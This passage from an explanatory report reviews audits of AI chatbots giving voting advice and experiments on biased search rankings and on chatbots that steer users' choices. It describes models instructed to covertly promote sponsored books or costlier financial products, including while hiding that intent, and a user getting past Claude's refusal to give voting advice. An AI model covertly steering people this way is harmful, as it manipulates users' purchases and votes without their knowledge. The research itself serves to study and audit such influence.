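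The German design shows how well an assistant would serve the average voter, while the Dutch design shows how each party would be affected. The Dutch design matters more for a small party, because an assistant can serve most voters well and still never recommend that party.

The studies also differ in how they score advice to vote for a party similar to the right one. In the German study, such advice lowers the voter's congruence by only a few points, while the Dutch study counts it as wrong.

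Finally, the verdict depends on what voters would do without the assistant. The Dutch authority found that chatbots did worse than tools built to give voting advice. Someone who would otherwise vote without looking up any party's positions might still do better with the assistant's advice. The German results give some support to this, but only for three issues.

The German study covered only three issues, so it can't separate parties that differ mainly on other subjects, such as foreign policy, and its expert model may pick the wrong party for many people. The Dutch profiles were typical of particular parties, while real voters often combine positions from several. In both studies, the simulated voters stated all their views at once, and those in the German study gave them as numbers. A real user might mention only rent and immigration, or use an assistant that has access to months of their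 past conversations.

Parties also change their positions. The German experts placed them in 2024, before the campaign was over, and a model's training data may come from earlier or later. This could account for some of the disagreement, but using newer positions could also increase it. If the CDU/CSU had become stricter on immigration after the experts placed it, an up-to-date matching rule would send more strict voters to the CDU/CSU and fewer to the AfD, which would make the AfD's surplus even larger.

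### How reliable is the baseline?

A matching rule can be wrong even if it is explicit and easy to check. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes three weak points in voting tools. Candidates can misreport their positions, designers choose how to calculate similarity, and whoever writes the questions decides which disagreements count. Research on data from Smartvote found that seemingly small choices at each of these points can substantially change recommendations.

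The invented voter shows how this can happen. Some rules square the distances, which penalises one large disagreement more than several small ones. Applied to the same numbers, such a rule gives

A: −(3 × 1² + 5 × 1² + 2 × 2²) = −16

B: −(5 × 2²) = −20

and now A is the better match. An assistant that recommended A would be wrong by one reasonable rule and right by another.

An auditor can allow for this by first measuring how often two established tools disagree, much as search auditors compared two identical accounts. If StemWijzer and Kieskompas named different parties for 25 percent of the profiles, it would not be unusual for a chatbot to differ from StemWijzer for 30 percent. Disagreements that keep benefiting the same party, rather than being spread evenly over the parties, suggest favouritism instead of noise.

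Matching rules of this kind don't account for tactical voting. The Los Angeles voter in The Philadelphia Inquirer's story, a liberal Democrat, wanted to know how to stop a Republican from reaching the second round of the mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman. Whether that was good advice can't be judged from her policy views, because it depended on how other people would vote. Bass and Raman both advanced to the second round.

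### Audits around the elections of 2026

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested five models with web search during the campaign for Japan's lower house. Every day for a week, they asked each model 25 questions on behalf of each of 44 imaginary people, who differed in gender, region and type of area. Twenty-four of the questions stated a position on one issue, such as that Japan should spend at least 2 percent of GDP on defence, and asked which party to vote for. The test produced 36,300 requests, with two days missing for one model.

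The voter's stance changed the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details changed them by only 0.5 to 7. A good adviser should give stance more weight than demographics if people ask about policy. But all five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning stances.

This result could come from the model breaking ties. Eleven parties were competing and each issue had only two sides, so several parties probably shared most stances, leaving the model to choose among roughly equal matches. Even a slight preference could then decide every answer, as it did when models chose among identical skincare products. A profile with all twelve positions would be a fairer test, because fewer parties would fit it.

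The web pages that assistants find may determine who wins such ties. *VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) analysed the sources that four of these models cited. News outlets accounted for 46 to 61 percent of the citations, self-published sources such as party and candidate websites for 25 to 44 percent, and independent institutions for at most 3 percent. A party that publishes plenty of free material on every issue would therefore have an advantage.

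Zhang and Xiao also tested whether campaigns could exploit this by rewriting pages. General rewriting rarely helped a particular party, because most election pages mention several. Rewriting in favour of a named party or candidate more often increased its presence in the answers, especially when the rewrite reorganised the page or strengthened an argument. But they counted every mention, including unfavourable ones, so greater presence doesn't necessarily mean more recommendations.

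Before Hungary's 2026 election, Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of beliefs that matched particular parties. The systems consistently recognised the views of Viktor Orbán's Fidesz but often misclassified those of Tisza, an opposition party that rose to prominence only in 2024. ChatGPT assigned match percentages to many parties, including some that weren't running, but never to Tisza. In half of the cases, it directed people with Tisza's views to the small Democratic Coalition, which had little chance of reaching the 5 percent of votes needed to enter parliament. Voters who followed this advice might choose a party that fit their views almost as well, but they would probably waste their vote.

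Chatbots also seem to rarely recommend local parties. The Dutch authority repeated its test for the municipal elections of March 2026, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026). *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the software company Beeble, reports that fewer than 1 percent of the recommendations from five chatbots named a specific local party, although such parties often win a large part of the municipal vote. The figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with the shopping audits, in which regional companies also hardly appeared.

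### When the assistant declines to answer

Some providers try to stop their assistants from giving voting advice. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT helps voters in another way, by showing registration deadlines and polling places from the organisation Democracy Works.

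Refusals are unreliable. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tested usually recommended a party when pressed. In Hungary, ChatGPT and Gemini offered substantive guidance while saying they could not advise on voting. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), the campaign group Ekō found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI recommended candidates before Brazil's 2026 elections, in violation of electoral law. The Los Angeles voter got past Claude's initial refusal by asking for links to progressive groups and for strategic options.

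Refusal rates also depend heavily on the model and the question. *LLMs as voting advice machines* tested 12 models with six imaginary American voters and collected 1,440 answers. The models declined to choose in 51.4 percent of them, recommended the Democrat in 25.1 percent and the Republican in 23.5 percent. In Barmettler's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the referendum questions in their main version, though the smaller Gemini 3 Flash had advised thousands of Germans. The German prompt required only a party name, which may have discouraged refusals, so the German study can't show how often an ordinary voter would get an answer.

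An auditor can't discard the refusals, because the assistant may refuse more often for one party's profiles than for another's. Suppose that 100 profiles match party A and 100 match party B, and the assistant answers 90 of the first group and 45 of the second. If every recommendation is correct, its accuracy is 100 percent, but A still receives twice as many recommendations as B. The auditor would see this imbalance in the separate refusal rates, 10 percent for A's profiles and 55 percent for B's, but not in the overall rate of 32.5 percent. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) found a similar difference when it asked older models for predictions about the 2024 US election. Claude 3 Haiku refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump.

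People disagree about whether assistants should refuse to give voting advice. The Dutch authority wants providers to stop people using chatbots for this purpose, and van der Burgt compares this to chatbots' existing refusal to help with improvised weapons. Dutch law offers few ways to enforce it. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government said that the EU's AI Act classifies systems used to influence how people vote as high-risk, but that national law was not yet sufficient to regulate general chatbots used as voting aids. Heerma (2026) told parliament in *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen* that the interior ministry had therefore begun talks with providers, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

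The best argument against a general refusal is that it might hurt the voters who know least. In the German study, the predicted gain in congruence was 43 percent higher for people with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest, and 32 percent higher for the least educated than for the most educated. Traditional voting tools mostly attract young, educated people who are already interested in politics. Atkinson and Saproza hope assistants will reach the others, because so many people already use assistants for everyday questions.

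That hope is uncertain, at least for age. In AlgoSoc's Dutch survey, only 5.9 percent of people aged 55 and older were likely to ask AI for voting advice, about a third of the share among those under 35 (University of Amsterdam, 2025). Yet older respondents had more to gain from Gemini's advice in the German study.

A compromise is to let assistants explain the parties' positions without choosing a party. Wahl.Chat, a German chatbot from 2025, answers questions from party manifestos and tells the user when a manifesto doesn't address the subject. This makes errors easier to check, but the assistant can still favour a party through the order in which it mentions the parties and the promises it leaves out. An audit would then have to compare the descriptions of the parties, and there is no rule for doing so as simple as the distance formula.

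## Experiments on biased search rankings and spoken answers

Audits of voting advice can't show whether voters follow it. Years before ChatGPT existed, psychologists were using imitation search engines to test how biased information influences voters.

The best-known experiments come from *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, which Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published in 2015. The effect is the shift in people's preferences after they use a search engine whose results favour one side. Epstein (2023) attached the paper to his testimony before the US Senate.

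### Five experiments with a mock search engine

The five experiments had 4,556 participants and followed the same procedure:

1. Participants read a short biography of each candidate, rated the candidates, and said whom they would vote for if they had to choose that day.
2. They spent up to 15 minutes on Kadoodle, a mock search engine that looked like Google. It offered 30 real search results on five pages, with links to copies of real web pages.
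3. Everyone had access to the same 30 results, but the order depended on the group. One group saw the pages most favourable to candidate A first and those most favourable to candidate B last. Another group saw the reverse. In the first four experiments, a control group saw an order that favoured neither.
4. Participants answered the same questions again.

In the first four experiments, Epstein and Robertson asked Americans about the 2010 Australian election, in which Julia Gillard faced Tony Abbott. They chose a foreign election so that participants would have no settled opinions. Three of these experiments took place in San Diego with 102 people each, and the fourth took place online with 2,100 people. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 national election, with 2,150 people who had not yet voted. One group saw results that favoured Rahul Gandhi, another saw results that favoured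 Arvind Kejriwal, and the third saw results that favoured Narendra Modi.

In some experiments the researchers disguised the bias by moving one opposing page into third or fourth place. In the third experiment, which used this disguise, no participant showed any awareness of the bias. In India, 0.5 percent did. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" participants and then checked their comments for signs of awareness. They didn't ask about bias directly because a leading question might have suggested it.

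### What vote manipulation power measures

Epstein and Robertson reported their results as vote manipulation power, or VMP:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people in the biased groups who backed the favoured candidate before the search, and x′ is the number who backed that candidate afterwards. If support rises from 50 people in 100 to 70, the VMP is 20/50, or 40 percent, although support rose by 20 percentage points. The same 20-point rise gives a VMP of 100 percent if support starts at 20 percent, and 25 percent if it starts at 80 percent.

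The raw counts in the paper make it possible to calculate both figures.

| Experiment | People in biased groups | Backed favoured candidate before | After | VMP | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego, fourth result swapped | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, third result swapped | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| US, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
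| India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

Epstein and Robertson also describe VMP as the proportion of undecided voters whom a biased ranking can sway. This overstates the proportion about twofold in the American experiments. In the online experiment, the favoured candidates gained a net 260 votes from 1,400 people, or 18.6 percent, while the VMP was 37.1 percent.

VMP does have a useful meaning in a two-candidate race that starts level, because it then equals the winner's lead. A shift from 50–50 to 70–30 creates a lead of 40 points. This is why the paper's formula for the largest margin that a search engine could overturn is correct under its assumptions:

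W = i × u × VMP

where i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those who are undecided. Suppose that 80 percent of voters are online, 10 percent of these are undecided, and the VMP is 25 percent. The undecided voters who are online make up 8 percent of the electorate. If they would otherwise split 4–4, the ranking makes it 5–3, a lead of 2 points. The formula assumes that all of them see the biased results and that the effect lasts until they vote.

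The computer scientist Katharina Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that VMP adds together the effects of opposite manipulations, while a real search engine would favour only one candidate. In the online experiment, Gillard gained 24.6 points in the group that saw results favouring her, and Abbott gained 12.6 in his. But the control group moved 6.3 points toward Gillard. After adjusting for that shift, the biased rankings added 18.3 points for Gillard and 18.9 for Abbott, so the average represents both effects well. It is less representative in the first San Diego experiment, where Abbott gained one vote in the group that saw results favouring him and three in the control group.

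Zweig's objection is most serious for India, because with three candidates VMP can exceed 100 percent. If each candidate starts with 200 supporters in a group of 600 and rises to 420 in the group whose search rankings favour them, the VMP is 110 percent. In the actual data, the favoured candidate gained between 2 and 4 percent of all participants, depending on the candidate. Zweig considers this effect important for close elections, but much smaller than the figures Epstein usually quotes.

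Those figures are 20 and 80 percent. Zweig traces the 20 percent to a recalculation of the Indian result. In India, 133 people switched to the favoured candidate and 56 switched away, for a net gain of 77. Epstein and Robertson removed the 56, which raised the VMP from 10.6 to 19.8 percent, and argued that a search engine could learn not to show biased results to such people. But removing everyone who switched away from the favoured candidate would show an effect even if the ranking had none. If 50 people switched in each direction by chance, only the 50 who switched toward the favoured candidate would be counted.

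The 80 percent figure comes from one subgroup, moderate Republicans, in the American online experiment. The researchers compared many overlapping subgroups, and chance usually exaggerates the most extreme of many results. Even so, *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from Epstein's research programme, describes the 2015 experiments as shifting the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters".

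### Do warnings help?

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the online experiment with 3,600 people from 39 countries, mostly Americans. This time the candidates were David Cameron and Ed Miliband, who were competing in the British election of 2015. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the search engine:

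- Without a warning, the VMP was 39.0 percent, close to the original 37.1.
- With a banner saying that the results favoured a named candidate, it was 22.1 percent.
- With the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured, it was 13.8 percent.

If support started near 50 percent, these figures correspond to gains of roughly 20, 11 and 7 points. The detailed labels also led people to spend more time on lower-ranked pages, especially from the sixteenth result onward, where the labels switched to the other candidate.

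In the 2017 experiment, warning people about the bias weakened its effect, although Epstein and Robertson had suggested in 2015 that awareness might strengthen it. Participants in 2015 who noticed the bias had shifted slightly further toward the favoured candidate than those who hadn't, and the same pattern appeared in 2017 among people who received no warning. But people who notice bias on their own may differ from the rest, for example by reading more of the one-sided pages. The warnings are better evidence of how awareness changes the effect, because they were randomly assigned.

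Such warnings would be hard to provide on a real search engine. In the experiment, four people had rated every page in advance. An automatic system would have to recognise political bias by itself, and Epstein and colleagues cite research in which even trained people identified biased language less than 60 percent of the time.

They also report that only alternating the results between the two candidates prevented the effect completely. This is nearly true by definition, since an alternating list has no favoured candidate. Alternating would also be hard outside a two-candidate race, since a search for running shoes might have 40 brands competing for first place.

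### One answer instead of thirty results

A search engine that answers questions directly is closer to an assistant than one that only lists links. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on such answers with 1,736 Americans, again using Australian elections.

In two of these experiments, some participants saw a box above the search results with a statement such as "Tony Abbott is the better candidate". When the results had the same bias as the box, the VMP was 48.7 percent with the box and 44.1 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. People who saw the box clicked on an average of 3.35 results, compared with 4.25 for those who didn't. When the results were balanced, the box alone produced a VMP of 38.6 percent.

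That second result is odd because participants became more willing to vote for the candidate in the box without coming to like or trust that candidate significantly more than the opponent. The researchers point out that the box contained almost no information. Participants who knew nothing about either politician may also have just repeated the answer they had read, which would be a weaker influence than a change of opinion.

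The third experiment used "Dyslexa", an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Participants chose from a list of ten questions about two Australian politicians, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, and heard the answers in a synthetic voice. The VMP was 43.8 percent among people who asked one question, 59.5 percent among those who asked four and 65.8 percent among those who asked six. If support started at 50 percent, it rose by about 22 percentage points after one question and 33 after six.

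Repetition also made the bias easier to notice. Only 5 percent of participants reported bias after one answer, compared with 41 percent after six. When the second of the six answers favoured the other candidate, the share who reported bias fell to 7 percent, but the VMP was still 50.0 percent.

These numbers are large partly because the answers made factual claims about the candidates. One version said that Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, and the other version swapped the names. An American who knows nothing else about the two men has a good reason to prefer whichever one supposedly wants closer ties with the United States. The experiment therefore shows that people act on what a voice assistant tells them about candidates they don't know, even when it is made up. It does not show what happens if an assistant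 gives accurate facts but praises one candidate more warmly or mentions that candidate first.

The paper projects its answer-box result onto a US election with 150 million voters, 10 percent of them undecided:

0.10 × 0.39 × 0.5 × 150,000,000 ≈ 2.9 million votes

The factor of 0.5 correctly turns the VMP into a share of voters. But the calculation assumes that every undecided voter hears biased answers and knows as little about the candidates as the participants knew about Abbott.

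### Other topics and repeated exposure

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, ran the experiment on topics other than elections. They recruited 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic in question, and used the same percentage-increase measure as before.

| Question | Backed favoured view before | After | Increase | Rise in points |
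|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is artificial intelligence useful or dangerous? | 124 of 246 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 |
| Is fracking helpful or dangerous? | 136 of 286 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 |
| Are people born gay, or do they choose to be? | 135 of 252 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 |

The effect was smallest for sexual orientation, the topic whose arguments participants knew best. The bias wasn't hidden, and half of the people in the biased fracking groups noticed it. Three topics are too few to support the title's "anything at all", but they show that the effect isn't limited to unknown politicians. The data date from March 2016, when few people had used a chatbot for anything serious, so opinions about AI may be harder to shift now.

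An experiment with a single biased search might understate the influence of a search engine that people use every day. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) exposed participants to the same bias three times in a row and asked about their vote after each round.

| Setting | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, Trump and Clinton | 14.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% |
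| Imitation of X, Australian candidates | 49.7% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Imitation of Alexa, Australian candidates | 72.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% |

A VMP of 98.6 percent means the favoured candidate's support almost doubled. For Trump and Clinton, whom participants knew well, the three figures correspond to only about 7, 10 and 11 percentage points, again assuming that support started at 50 percent.

Epstein and colleagues call the effect of repetition additive, but each round added less than the one before. In the search experiment, the second round added 5.9 percentage points to the VMP and the third only 2.4. If the pattern continued, a hundred searches would have far less than a hundred times the effect of one. All the rounds also took place in one sitting, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when weeks of other news separate them.

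The Alexa results are also hard to reconcile with the previous ones. Six biased answers produced a VMP of 65.8 percent in the 2022 paper, while in 2025 two answers about the same two politicians produced 72.1 percent. The questions and the selection of participants differed somewhat. In the later experiment, people had to state their vote four times, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The researchers hadn't preregistered their methods, meaning they hadn't published their plan before collecting the data.

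### When the first page is balanced

A biased ranking can influence people in two ways. They may give more weight to a page because it ranks higher, which psychologists call an order effect. Or they may read only the first few pages and adopt the view that most of them express, which is an exposure effect. The Kadoodle experiments can't separate the two effects. Everyone had access to all 30 results, but most people spent most of their time on the first page. In the biased American groups, at least five of the six results on that page favoured the same candidate, so someone who read four of them had probably seen only one side.

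Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, designed a preregistered experiment to isolate the effect of result order. They chose five debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist, and recruited people with mild opinions about them. Each participant saw ten results, half in favour and half against. Only the order varied, across three levels of ranking bias.

Most participants changed their opinion after searching, but the change didn't differ between the levels of bias. Putting the supporting pages at the top had no detectable effect when the same page of results contained an equal number of opposing pages. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but its results suggest that order alone is unlikely to explain the large shifts in the Kadoodle experiments.

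In a further analysis, Draws and colleagues found signs of an exposure effect: people tended to adopt the majority view among the pages they had examined. This evidence is weaker because participants chose what to read. Someone already leaning toward zoos may have clicked on more pages in favour of them. An experiment could test for this effect more directly by randomly assigning people to read three pages for zoos and one against, or the reverse.

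Epstein's later papers list this study as having "partially or fully replicated" the search engine manipulation effect. Its main result is evidence against the effect, although the study tested a narrower claim. Other research groups provide better support, having found that biased search results shifted opinions about vaccination and medical treatments. According to Draws and colleagues, the first page of results was one-sided in those experiments too.

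Epstein instead attributes the effect to trust in high-ranking results, which he says people learn because most searches are for simple facts and the correct answer is nearly always at the top. In his Senate testimony, he described an experiment in which people first searched for simple facts, with the answers placed at random positions in the results. Biased results in a later political search then had less influence. This fits his theory, but an exposure effect could also explain it, because people who have just had to look further down a list may keep doing so and find the other side's pages.

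Assistants control both which options they include and how they order them. If exposure is the main cause, an assistant that names five phones in a biased order may do little harm, while one that leaves out three of them could have a large influence.

### From a mock election to a real one

Most of the large effects come from people choosing between unfamiliar candidates. In the American online experiment, the VMP was 38.7 percent for participants who knew little about the candidates and 19.3 percent for the few who said they knew them well. In India, where participants knew the candidates well, it was 10.6 percent. But in the experiment on Cameron and Miliband, participants who knew the candidates better shifted less when the results favoured Cameron and more when they favoured Miliband.

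An experiment with Australian candidates unfamiliar to its participants is therefore a poor guide to a presidential election. It may be a better guide to a ballot with dozens of local contests, or to shopping for an unfamiliar product. Someone buying a first bread machine may know as little about the brands as the Americans knew about Gillard and Abbott.

Participants also had only one source of information. Kadoodle's pages had no working links, and nobody saw an opponent's advertisement or talked to a friend before voting. Epstein and Robertson argue that this resembles a country with one dominant search engine, where a candidate can't counter a biased ranking. But voters in such countries still watch television, read newspapers and talk to each other, and any of these could weaken the effect.

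The paper cites an estimate from real elections by the economists DellaVigna and Kaplan. As Fox News, a conservative television network, expanded into new American markets, they compared voting in places that had received the channel with voting elsewhere. They estimated that the channel shifted between 0.4 and 0.7 percent of votes to conservative candidates. That is a small fraction of the shifts on Kadoodle, partly because it covers all voters, not just undecided ones who saw the material. Even so, the estimate implied a shift of more than 10,000 votes in Florida in 2000, where 537 votes decided the presidential election.

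The most important gap is that participants stated their preference minutes after reading, and none of these experiments measured it again a week later. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect may be temporary, since opinions that change in a laboratory sometimes change back within hours. They expect months of biased results to produce stable preferences, as repeated advertising does for brands, but this is a conjecture. The gap matters less for purchases, because someone who searches for a phone may buy one the same evening.

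### Rankings where people spend their own money

Outside the laboratory, people click more on higher-ranked results. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks that Epstein and Robertson cite, the first result received 32.5 percent of clicks and the second 17.6 percent. This gap doesn't prove that position causes clicks, because a good search engine puts the best page first. Stronger evidence is that the last result on the first page received 2.4 times as many clicks as the first result on the second page, though the two should be almost equally relevant.

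Direct answers draw attention away from the links below them. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of 112 million searches, in which the first result received 26.0 percent of clicks when the page had no answer box and 19.6 percent when it had one. The searches that trigger an answer box may differ from the others, and clicks do not measure purchases.

Showing results in random order separates the effect of position from the effect of relevance. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2018) used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. These customers were choosing real hotels for their own trips, but a higher position didn't mean that a hotel was a better match. Position affected which hotels they clicked on, but not whether they booked a hotel once they had clicked on it. Ursu estimated the average effect of one position at $1.92, lower than earlier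 estimates from non-random rankings.

The hotel data and the experiment on balanced search results both suggest that rankings mainly affect which options people look at, and have much less influence on how people judge the options they have examined.

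## Experiments on people who choose with a chatbot

A search engine can influence people through the selection and order of its results. A chatbot can also describe one option more warmly than another, answer objections to the favored option and connect it to what the user has just written. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much influence this adds, mostly with chatbots they instructed to promote something.

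### Two novels and a sales assistant

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues ran the first of these tests on shopping. They asked 528 people in the UK to choose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The books had similar prices and ratings, so few participants were likely to have a strong preference.

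Each participant had ten minutes to discuss the books with a shopping assistant that ran on GPT-4. The assistant had hidden instructions to subtly favour one randomly chosen book by stressing its strengths and playing down its weaknesses, without lying. Participants then named the book they would want to buy, but did not buy it.

About 36 percent of choices depended on the direction of steering. In other words, the share of people choosing a given book was 36 percentage points higher when the assistant promoted it than when it promoted the other one. That figure compares two pushes in opposite directions, because no group talked to a neutral assistant. Suppose that n percent would choose *Norwegian Wood* after a neutral conversation, that promoting it adds a points, and that promoting its rival subtracts b points. The experiment then measured

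(n + a) − (n − b) = a + b = 36

so a single push moved choices by 18 points on average.

When the researchers asked whether the assistant had tried to influence them, 39 percent of participants failed to recognise that it had. Ordinary shoppers might notice less often, because the instructions had told participants that the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and a correct answer could earn them £2. Participants who noticed the steering still tended to choose the promoted book.

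### 2,012 readers and a random fifth of the books

In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, published in April 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. They expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each participant saw to count as sponsored, without telling the participants.

Because the sponsored books were selected at random, they were no better or worse than the others on average. Readers unaffected by the promotion would therefore choose one about 20 percent of the time, and any excess over that baseline is steering.

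The researchers compared one search condition with four chat conditions. In the search condition, participants saw pages of ten results with two sponsored books at the top. In the chat conditions, a language model recommended five books at a time, with the sponsored one first.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
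| Chat with sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade and hide the intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chat that still only placed sponsored books first added 4.4 points, which was not a significant increase. The standard errors imply a 95 percent interval of about −2 to 10 points, so a modest effect is possible. Readers in this chat condition chose sponsored books significantly more often than the 20 percent baseline, while those who used search did not.

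Telling the model to persuade added another 34.4 points with the same display, so most of the steering came from what the model wrote, not from the chat format. The researchers used five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b) and found no significant differences between them within any condition.

Salvi and colleagues also found that the models' descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average and used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often than their descriptions of other books. The models attached caveats or warnings to the other books 55 percentage points more often, and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 percentage points more often. They rarely gave demonstrably false praise.

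Playing down the other books may have influenced readers more than praising the sponsored one. Readers were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the model had been especially cautious or brief about the alternatives. This is only a correlation, because each model chose its tactics in response to the reader. A model might have said less about the alternatives because the reader already liked the sponsored book.

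The models named all five books in each set, so counting mentions would not reveal this kind of favouritism. Auditors could detect it by comparing the length of the descriptions and the number of caveats.

### What readers noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then identified the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of these books that were actually sponsored, counting people who reported no bias as zero.

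In the main persuasion condition, 22.3 percent of readers reported bias, and 80.1 percent of the books they identified were sponsored:

0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

The low score mostly reflects people who noticed nothing, since those who noticed bias usually knew which books the model was promoting. When the model was told to hide its intent, only 14.6 percent reported bias. Hiding it also made the promotion less effective, partly because the model wrote more about the alternatives, but readers still chose sponsored books twice as often as expected by chance.

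The labels had less effect than the researchers expected. Participants in that condition were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a label, but more than half still chose a sponsored book. That share was 5.7 points lower than in the unlabelled condition, a difference that was not significant. Its 95 percent interval, again calculated from the standard errors, runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1. The labels may therefore have had a useful effect, but they didn't remove most of the steering.

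This comparison is also slightly less reliable than the others because people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group in February.

The detection score of 35.1 percent in the labelled condition seems low, given that the label was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the way the chatbot described the books. If so, the score measures whether people thought the chatbot was biased more than whether they saw the label.

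Warnings were more effective in Epstein's search experiments, where a banner nearly halved the effect of biased results. This may be because those participants could open pages that favoured the other candidate. A reader who sees "Sponsored" next to a novel learns nothing new about the other four novels, and still depends on the same chatbot to describe them.

In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared versions of the same answer that differed only in where an ad appeared. They tended to prefer positions where the ad was harder to notice, and adding a label to the ad shifted their preference toward the end of the answer. A provider that followed these preferences would probably put labelled ads where fewer people would notice them. The study collected opinions on 258 conversations but didn't measure purchases, so it can't show which position sells more.

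### A book or a dollar

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether participants valued the books they had chosen. Each participant could keep the book or take one dollar instead. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3 to 38.7 percent across the five conditions, with no significant differences between them.

About two thirds of participants in every condition gave up their book for a dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. The researchers conclude that the models generated genuine conviction, because more people should have taken the money if persuasion had left them with books they didn't want. But many participants apparently cared little about which book they had picked, and such people should be easier to steer than someone about to spend $1,000 on a phone.

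The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the same choice again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points in chat with neutral descriptions and by 1.2 points with search. About 35 percent of people in the persuasion conditions had kept the book the first time, so roughly one in seven of them changed their mind.

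### A choice with a wrong answer

Nobody can prove that a reader chose the wrong novel, so Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice in which one option always pays less. Participants decided how much of an allowance to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3 percent.

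If a participant invests x units per period, the payout is proportional to

(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

The index multiplies this number by the same amount for both providers, so its ups and downs can't change which one is better. Someone who invests 100 units gets 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 with A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with B, so B is better. Someone who invests 45 gets 39.1 with A and 37.8 with B, so A is better.

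Without advice, 63.7 percent of participants chose the better provider. The share was 87.2 percent when a GPT-5 mini chatbot had instructions to promote that provider, and 34.4 percent when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

The same technology therefore prevented or caused mistakes, depending on its instructions. Steering isn't harmful in itself, because an assistant that favours a product for being better can save its users money.

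In another condition, the researchers told participants that their bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which provider they chose. This disclosure made no significant difference. With it, 90.0 percent chose correctly when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 35.2 percent when it promoted the worse one. But participants did not know which provider would earn the bank its bonus, so they couldn't tell which way the chatbot might be biased, whereas the labels in the book experiment marked the promoted products.

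Greubel and colleagues also paid people a commission to give the advice. These advisers had less influence than the chatbot. When they promoted the worse provider, 48.8 percent of investors still chose the better one. In a smaller test, people who said they worked as financial advisers had more influence than the first group, but still less than the chatbot.

The participants were playing for real money, but choosing the wrong provider cost them very little. For someone who invested 100 units per period, the index's average growth implies a loss of about 22 units, or roughly 6 pence, so few participants had a reason to check the chatbot's arithmetic. The same fees on a pension would cost far more, and savers might be more careful.

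### Ordinary assistants and a 15-euro budget

The chatbots that changed the most choices in these experiments all had instructions to promote something. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, also tested ChatGPT and Gemini without such instructions. They gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they did not spend. They randomly assigned each person to ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a customised ChatGPT instructed to steer people toward more expensive products within the budget.

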